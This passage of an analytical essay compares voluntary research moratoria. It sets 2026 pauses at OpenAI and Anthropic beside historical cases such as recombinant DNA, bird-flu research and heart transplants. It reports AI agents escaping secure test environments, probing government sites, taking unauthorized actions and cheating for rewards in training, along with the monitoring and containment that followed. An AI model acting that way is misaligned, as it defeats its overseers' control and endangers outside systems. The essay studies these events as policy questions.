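Altman said in late July that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, but in the remarks Axios reported, he did not say which training or for how long. OpenAI gave more detail in August. It first slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. Then, on 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks. Models can learn to earn these rewards by cheating or doing harm, and both OpenAI and Anthropic traced part of their problems to this stage.

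OpenAI was still committed under its policy to pausing development at the critical level until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the model in the July incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company was rewriting the policy when it announced the August pause. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was keeping an old promise or making a new decision. During the pause, it added monitoring meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to stop the model if they could not resolve the alert in that time.

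Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Around the end of August, it disclosed that it had paused some work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly suspended its own tests. For several weeks it had also stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workspaces where models practise tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but training in some high-risk environments was still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

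If the several-week pause began soon after the July incidents, Anthropic had probably already paused this training when it said in mid-August that it did not need a pause. The two statements may be consistent, because a company can stop using some environments while continuing work on its most capable models. But outsiders could not have known about the pause until Anthropic chose to disclose it.

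The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

Some people in the industry credited the July statement for the pauses. "Pacing the frontier success story?" asked Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, in a post quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The incidents are a more likely cause. Altman said that the hack had forced OpenAI's first pause, and both companies stopped the kinds of training and testing that had just gone wrong. The signatories had asked the government to act and made no requests of their employers.

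Staff may have had more influence through the threat of leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. The company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former head of its mission alignment work had all recently left.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

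### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. His second was the July incident, in which he thought the agents had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

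Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check the companies' safety claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay did not stop any training, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

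Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He compared such research to investigating human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models, he argued, give safety researchers plenty to study, and "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair reason for preferring a pause now to one in 2023, though a pause then could also have given governments time to write rules, which was one of the 2023 letter's purposes.

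Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay the same day, writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Musk also sells Anthropic a large amount of data-centre capacity. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial that said Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country", conceded that his rivals had joined him.

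Of these men, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter, and it was easier for them to agree to pacing than to a six-month halt. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot observe how fast a company could otherwise have gone, so they can check very little of what a chief executive promises when he endorses pacing in this sense.

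### Who objected

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement. *Mark Zuckerberg e Jensen Huang se juntam contra a pausa no desenvolvimento* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expected the market to make models safe. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought existing laws were enough to hold companies responsible. Zuckerberg's other reasons were liability and competition. Within days, plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals were making a similar argument, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026).

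Both men had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use for training. Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and an agreement that fixed everyone's speed might have kept it behind. But Meta also had good reason to welcome a slowdown that applied only to the leaders, and Zuckerberg did not ask for one.

When reporters at his golf resort in Ireland asked about the essay, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

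The administration later did somewhat more than this suggested. Amodei said in November that it had issued a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" recommending steps like his embedded evaluators, and had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. But the hotline is a small part of what the staff had asked for in July, since it is hard to imagine countries slowing down together if they cannot tell each other about accidents.

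### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

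The pause lasted until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

This was the broadest stop that either company announced in 2026, because it covered all training of the strongest models rather than selected kinds. It was also the hardest for OpenAI to avoid. The company had just discovered that it could not reliably contain the models it was training, and continuing would have risked a third break-out. Berg and his colleagues had asked biologists in 1974 to stop before anything went wrong, whereas OpenAI stopped after two break-outs.

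### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

No such incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

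He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Such a wait slows recursive self-improvement directly, because the company cannot use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends.

The essay describes two other delays that are easily confused with the six-week one. Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it improved its software for detecting misuse, and it had restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei applies it to pretraining, so the model did not exist yet.

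| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, several weeks after the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models; some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Better monitoring and more secure test environments; some high-risk environments stayed closed |
| OpenAI, two weeks from August | Some reinforcement learning | Other training | The end of the two weeks, with new monitoring |
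| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products | New containment, including no live internet access during training |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development | Anthropic's own judgement of its progress on security and alignment |

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise that would have required it to stop under conditions it had published in advance. The November delay has an earliest end date, but the company alone decides what counts as enough progress.

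### How much time the delays buy

The day after the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of both measures. In its model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

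A six-week pause can set Anthropic back by just a few days because only pretraining stopped. The estimate assumes that the company's other research and development continues. Its researchers can keep testing better training methods during the pause, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, provided the company keeps to it the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

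A 14-day wait after each new model could add up to a four-week delay. A single wait sets research back by much less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, for example, they complete 14 days' worth of work during the wait instead of 16.8, a loss of 2.8. These losses accumulate with each wait, and every model that arrives late is also late in helping to build the next one. The losses grow if later models bring larger gains in speed.

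Amodei suggested a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research and development continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
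| 14-day wait | The company keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | It begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months, then 3.5 to 5 months, to the same first two milestones; 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait |

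These numbers look more precise than they are. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain, and both sets of estimates come from the same model, so neither independently supports the other. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to find small delays inadequate. Its forecasts can also change quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every contributor expected AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

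Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The delays would have to be many times longer than those in the model to add that much time, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not do so, even with the longer wait. Anthropic's version also falls short of the assumptions behind the estimates, because the company calls it an experiment and has not said that it will continue until AI research is fully automated.

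### Did development slow down?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

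The estimate is for October, after Anthropic's partial pause but before its delay to pretraining, so it cannot show the effect of that delay. It shows that the company moved faster overall despite the partial pause, but not how fast it would have moved without it.

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers the models that companies have released. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose release OpenAI had slowed in August. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within about a week. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

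Companies therefore kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn, despite the pauses. But the index is poorly suited to detecting pauses this short. At 14 points a year, losing a full six weeks of progress would lower the top score by about 1.6 points, much less than the gap between Fable 5.2 and the first Astra, and losing two or three days would have no visible effect. The model that Anthropic delayed in November also won't appear in the index until the company has trained and released it.

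If METR is right about the acceleration, each day of delay now prevents more progress than it used to. A company working twice as fast as before would lose twelve weeks' worth of progress at its old pace if it stopped completely for six weeks. But Anthropic stopped only one part of its work, and AI models can keep speeding up the rest.

### A real cost, a token or a bid for favourable rules

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is plausible for Anthropic's commercial position. A delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI, so his description is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate.

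Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion by joining the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

The delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than it appears. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were faking such a public delay, someone inside would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they have the access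 that Amodei describes and are free to publish what they find.

Critics who fear superintelligence mostly accept that the delay is real but consider it far too small. Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the slower speed to 85. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude models before AI reaches a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would delay AI by at most 12 weeks in total, and by less in practice because some research would continue during the waits.

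Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Whether people see 14 days as a sensible first step or an insult depends mainly on how hard they think the safety problem is, and the experiments of 2026 cannot resolve that disagreement.

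David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still chairs the president's science advisers, suspected another motive. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest course was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to their seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

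A person can distrust Anthropic's position without sharing Sacks's politics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company has more to gain than its rivals from rules that keep every company in its current place.

Sacks was right that nothing prevented either company from slowing down alone. Anthropic then slowed down slightly by delaying pretraining, without an antitrust exemption or a new law. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also set out what a law should contain, a few weeks before a new Congress was due to meet. Whatever its other purposes, the delay made his proposals more credible.

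Lobbying is a poor explanation for the earlier pauses. Anthropic kept its first pause quiet for weeks, whereas a company that paused mainly to impress legislators would have told them at once. OpenAI's September pause drew attention to a second failure of its security, and the company would surely have preferred to avoid that attention while it was reportedly preparing to go public.

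## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases are hard to rank because they differ so much. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for eleven days in September 2026 without needing anyone else's agreement, while Linus Pauling collected 11,021 names to persuade governments to stop testing nuclear bombs. But the same four questions apply to every case: whether people stopped, what policy followed, how long the technology was delayed, and whether its methods or uses changed.

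| Case | Compliance | Policy | Pace | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Paris refused in 1939; American physicists complied in 1940 | Fed into wartime secrecy | May have slowed Germany slightly | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1955–63 | Three governments stopped for almost three years | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Little effect on new weapons | Tests moved underground |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No known breach | NIH guidelines; no federal law | Seven months to two years for restricted experiments | Weakened bacteria, stricter laboratories |
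| Bird flu, from 2012 | No known breach in 2012; researchers refused in 2014 | US reviews, then a funding pause, then a funding ban | 12 months by choice; 38 months under the funding pause | A few projects became safer |
| Edited babies, from 2015 | One known defector, three children | Chinese criminal law; US bar with other causes too | No known birth since, though law and low demand may explain it | None; embryo research continued |
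| Mirror life, from 2024 | No known attempt to build one | Some funders refuse to pay; no law | Unknown | Would-be builders chose ordinary synthetic cells |
| Military work, 1985–2026 | Other people took the refused work | No treaty on autonomous weapons | Little | Google's promise on weapons lasted under seven years |
| Public AI letters, 2023–25 | None | May have hastened rules already under way | No good evidence of delay | Possibly company safety policies |
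| AI companies, 2026 | Companies carried out their own pauses | No binding limit on speed | Days to weeks, in one model | Tighter containment and monitoring |

The voluntary restraints that people kept seem to have caused little delay. There is no good evidence that any of them held back a technology by more than about two years. The delays were probably short because people who restrain themselves choose what to give up. The flu researchers paused after finishing the disputed experiments, and Anthropic delayed one stage of training while its other research continued. So high compliance can simply mean that the request was modest.

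Changes in direction lasted longest where people could still get most of what they wanted. Governments could develop warheads by testing underground, and biologists could copy genes in weakened bacteria. Google had no such substitute for military contracts, and it eventually dropped its promise.

### Which conditions mattered

Nine conditions might explain why some restraints held. Here, a restraint "held" if the people it covered mostly stopped for as long as they had agreed or been asked to. The five restraints that held come first.

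| Condition | Fission papers, 1940 | DNA, 1974 | Flu, 2012 | Mirror life, 2024 | AI companies, 2026 | Nuclear tests, 1958 | Edited babies, 2015 | Military work | AI letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did it hold?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | So far | Yes, briefly | Until 1961 | Until 2018 | Rarely | No |
| Narrowly named activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
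| Few able parties | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Signatories would do the work themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Funder or journal able to enforce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Low cost of waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Visible breaches | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
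| Exit condition | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Became a rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No organised opposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

These scores are judgements, and some are debatable. Nuclear testing, for example, is hard to score because the tests that stopped in 1958 were run by governments, not by the scientists who signed Pauling's petition.

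Restraint held most often where the signatories would otherwise have done the work. Unlike an outsider's signature, a researcher's promise to stop leaves one fewer person who might break the moratorium and gives colleagues some idea of what their competitors will do. The promises explain only part of the pattern, though, because people rarely promise to give up something they are determined to do.

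Enforcement also mattered. In four of the five restraints that held, funders or journal editors had power over the people they needed to restrain. In the fifth, the AI companies had no such overseer, but each was deciding only for itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the same idea in its draft treaty, suggesting that governments could begin restricting AI research through its publication and funding.

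A moratorium is also more likely to hold when scientists lose little by observing it, but the average loss can be misleading. Nearly every scientist lost nothing by waiting to edit embryos, yet He Jiankui expected fame for going first. When one defector can break a moratorium, its success depends on how much the person keenest to go ahead would lose by waiting. Organised opposition may be mostly a symptom of large losses, because people organise against restraints that would hurt them.

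Several conditions do not distinguish the cases that succeeded from those that failed. The 2023 pause letter failed even though it concerned perhaps four organisations and had a clear end date. Having few parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate but does not make them want one. A narrow definition seems necessary but not sufficient, since several narrowly defined restraints also broke down.

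A voluntary restraint can last longer once it becomes a rule. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept their informal moratorium on nuclear tests for less than three years, but none of them has tested in the atmosphere since the 1963 treaty. Because the rule usually comes after the voluntary restraint, it cannot explain why people complied at first.

Breaches would have been hard to detect in most of the restraints that held, so easier detection seems to go with weaker compliance, the reverse of what one would expect. One reason may be that undetected breaches are not counted. The insulin researchers in San Francisco kept their breach quiet for months, even though NIH had already written rules. Another may be that the pauses were mostly short and required little sacrifice, so few people had much reason to cheat.

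Comparing the same field at two times is more informative than comparing different fields, such as bird flu and missile defence. Szilard failed to stop physicists publishing in 1939, but Breit succeeded in 1940 with the help of the war and the journal editors. Flu researchers agreed to pause in 2012, when the leaders of the disputed work proposed it, and refused in 2014, when the request came mostly from outsiders.

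The list also omits a recent shock, which preceded several of the cases but isn't essential. War came before the secrecy of 1940, the missile crisis before the test ban, and laboratory accidents before the flu funding pause. No disaster preceded the DNA moratorium or the mirror-life warning.

### When trust is enough

A simple game-theory model shows why a letter can work in one field and fail in another. Suppose several labs must each decide whether to pause or race, and each lab's payoff depends on what the others do.

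| One lab's choice | All the others pause | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. A lab does best, with a payoff of 3, if every lab pauses, and worst, with a payoff of 0, if it pauses while another races. A lab that races gets 2 if all the others pause and 1 if they don't. Let *p* be the chance that all the others pause. The expected payoff is 3*p* for pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than one half.

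That is hard to reach when there are several labs. With five labs, each has four rivals. If each rival independently pauses with probability *q*, the chance that all four do is *q*<sup>4</sup>, which exceeds one half only if *q* is above about 84%. With ten labs, *q* must be above about 93%. A letter that raised each lab's probability of pausing from 70% to 80% would be unusually persuasive, but with five labs it would raise the chance that all four rivals pause only from 24% to 41%.

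Real labs don't decide independently. If one publicly commits itself, others may follow, and the required trust becomes easier to build.

Suppose instead that racing while everyone else pauses gives a lab 4 rather than 2, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market. Racing then gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than pausing, so no level of trust is enough to make pausing the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab races and gets 1, although each would have got 3 if they had all paused.

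A rule or a funder can change the payoffs. If every lab that races loses 2 points, a lab that races gets 2 points when the others pause and −1 when they don't, so pausing is better either way. But if inspectors catch only one racing lab in four, the expected penalty falls to half a point and racing is the better choice again. Detecting breaches therefore matters more as the temptation to cheat grows.

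A letter mostly changes beliefs, including beliefs about how dangerous a technology is, which affect what people expect to gain or lose by building it. Once Adamala and Glass believed that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic, they no longer wanted to build one, so the mirror-life group did not need to promise them that rivals would stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this for two competing firms. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint can both be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. A letter that builds trust is most useful at intermediate risk. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their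 progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

People disagree about which game describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, contrary to the common view that AI is a prisoner's dilemma between countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that either game is possible, depending on how much the winner gains and how much harm governments think losing control would do. They cite the public letters as evidence that this perceived harm is rising, but in their model a signatory's fears matter only if governments come to share them. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters.

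Two other models suggest that trust has limits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), more labs make racing more likely, and when one lab slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only partway to it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries agree to a pause, but if their computing power keeps growing, either could make a secret advance increasingly quickly. In one example, voluntary cooperation can last only until about the nineteenth month. Both results depend on assumed payoffs, but the second gives a reason to agree in advance on how a long pause will end or become a verified rule.

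### Who writes and who signs

Eleven people signed the DNA letter of 1974, 39 signed the flu pause, and 56 eventually joined the KAIST boycott. Each group got a quick response. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter of 2023, but no leading company paused. The smaller groups could stop their own experiments or refuse to collaborate.

Large numbers of signatures are more useful for persuading politicians. The Star Wars pledge did not deprive the programme of researchers, but it made it hard for officials to describe opponents as a fringe. The thousands of signatures Pauling collected served a similar purpose. Organisers therefore need different signatories depending on whether they want colleagues to stop their work or politicians to pass a law.

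Broad wording attracts people who disagree. The heads of three leading AI labs signed the extinction statement of 2023, which required no action from them, but not the letters that called for a pause or a prohibition. The superintelligence statement of 2025 drew a very wide range of supporters, who disagreed about whether it amounted to a ban. But compromise doesn't always add many names. Szilard softened his 1945 petition considerably and gained eleven more signatures.

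Insiders tend to write requests that they and their colleagues can accept. Berg's group, for instance, did not ask for a halt to the animal-DNA experiments that several of its members were already doing. Outsiders can ask for more because they have less to lose. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for much more, but the institute had no models of its own to stop training.

Rival letters weaken the claim that experts agree. After two groups of scientists published opposing statements on flu research in 2014, an official could cite respected scientists in support of either policy. The White House still paused funding three months later, but laboratory accidents probably influenced that decision more than either statement did.

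### Heart transplants after 1968

Two cases outside the nine offer a rough test of these conditions. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart, and hospitals around the world rushed to follow. Columbia University's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* (2017) counts 104 operations in 1968, with ten survivors. Patients' immune systems attacked the new hearts, and the drugs of the time could not reliably prevent this.

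Many surgeons then stopped transplanting hearts. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969. In *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges* (Cooley, Fung and colleagues), the surgeon Denton Cooley recalls that his group in Houston declared a moratorium after 15 or 20 transplants, when it became clear that patients were not living long. Surgeons performed only 18 heart transplants worldwide in 1970.

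The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey call such a halt a "clinical moratorium", in which doctors stop using a treatment on patients because the results are too poor, usually without a single letter or a common end date. They had used the term for an earlier episode in heart valve surgery, and Swazey, Watkins and Fox (1986) returned to it in *Assessing the Artificial Heart*.

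The case meets several of the conditions. The activity was narrow, the surgeons who stopped were the ones doing the operations, and deaths were hard to hide. Surgeons also had little to lose by waiting, since carrying on meant losing more patients. But many teams were able to operate and no single body could enforce a halt, which suggests that having few able teams or a central enforcer is not essential when the work is going badly.

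The halt was never complete. *History of Heart Transplantation* names four centres, in Cape Town, Stanford, Richmond and Paris, that continued their programmes through the 1970s. Stanford's team developed a way to take small samples of heart tissue and check them for rejection. In Britain, according to *Follow Your Heart*, the moratorium lasted until 1979, when Terence English performed the country's first successful transplant. Many other surgeons returned to heart transplantation in the 1980s because cyclosporine was much better at preventing rejection than earlier drugs.

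In this case, the surgeons who carried on helped those who paused. A surgeon in Houston lost nothing by pausing while Stanford continued, and could later use what Stanford had learned. The main risk fell on the patients having the operation, whereas an escaped virus could harm people anywhere. Whether a moratorium needs everyone's cooperation depends heavily on who would be harmed if one party continued.

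It is also unclear how much effect the moratorium had. Surgeons had strong reasons to stop without one, so the declarations may have mostly described a decline that was already happening. John Fung, another surgeon, argues in the same collection as Cooley that transplantation would not be a tenth as advanced if doctors had proceeded step by step. Stanford's record partly supports him, but it also shows that a few careful teams could make progress while most others waited.

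### The call to renounce solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. In January 2022, more than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars asked governments to commit to not using it. Their proposal, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, would also end public funding for developing the technology and ban outdoor experiments, patents and support in international institutions. More than 640 scholars now back the proposal.

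The conditions suggest that such a call would struggle. It covers five kinds of activity, it has no power over funders, and most of its supporters would not be doing the experiments. It also has organised opponents. In February 2023, more than 60 researchers, including the climate scientist James Hansen, published a letter asking for faster research and small field tests (Inside Climate News, *60 Scientists Call for Accelerated Research Into ‘Solar Radiation Management’*). Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argued that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future policymakers of knowledge they need.

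Funding has since grown sharply. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* puts it at $214 million for 2021–25, compared with $19.1 million for 2011–15. One company, Stardust Solutions, raised $75 million of the $214 million, but the rest is still about seven times the earlier figure. In 2025 a British government agency announced a £56.8 million programme that includes outdoor experiments (McElderry, 2025, *UK to fund outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering*). The call did not stop this growth, though funding might have been higher without it.

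Governments have not adopted the proposal either. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and passed neither (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026). In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as a sign that the field is coming into the open.

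One prominent experiment did end. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of reflective material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that the team suspended a test in Kiruna, Sweden, in 2021 after environmental groups and Indigenous communities objected. The non-use letter came later, so it cannot have caused that suspension. The researchers suspended the whole project in August 2023, and Harvard announced its end the following March. The letter may have added to the pressure by then, but Shaw and Stock said in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard's other geoengineering research would continue.

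The Kiruna protesters had a narrow target, one flight from one place, and the university needed local goodwill. In this they resembled the KAIST boycotters more than the hundreds of scholars who later opposed the whole field. But stopping careful researchers did not stop a start-up called Make Sunsets, which released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. The Mexican government responded by saying it would ban geoengineering. In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024), the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for "irresponsible actors".

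Supporters of non-use have no obvious condition for ending the restriction. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes a new article arguing that only full-scale use could show what the technology would do, and by then people would already be living with the consequences. If that is right, no safe experiment could justify lifting the restriction. Scientists who think smaller studies would be informative have little reason to accept such a restriction.

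### The limits of nine chosen cases

Both tests fit the conditions fairly well, but neither was blind, because the outcomes were known before anyone applied the conditions. The original nine cases were also scored with their outcomes known.

With so few cases, chance alone can produce an impressive pattern. If a condition unrelated to success were present in five of the nine cases at random, there would be 126 possible sets of five. In 21 of those sets, restraint held in at least four of the five cases, so the condition would have a one-in-six chance of looking like a good explanation. With nine such independent conditions, the chance that at least one would look that good is about 80%.

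The cases are not independent. Berg and Baltimore helped organise the DNA moratorium and signed a letter on embryo editing four decades later. The flu researchers took Asilomar as a model. Four of the nine cases come from biology and two from AI. Most of the organisers worked in the United States or Europe.

Famous cases are also the ones people cite. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for instance, uses Asilomar to argue that careful controls need not sacrifice scientific progress. Even Maas's much longer list leaves out most of the forgotten letters. A better test would be to take a random sample of letters, score the conditions without knowing what happened next, and then look up the results.

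## Which of these conditions frontier AI development meets

Frontier AI development meets a few of the conditions that helped earlier restraints hold. Only a handful of companies can do it, and several of the people who run them were among those who asked for a slowdown in 2026. But these companies would lose far more by waiting than Berg's colleagues did in 1974, and nobody can cut off their funding as NIH could for those scientists. American law may also forbid the companies to agree on a pause.

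### A handful of companies and a lead of months

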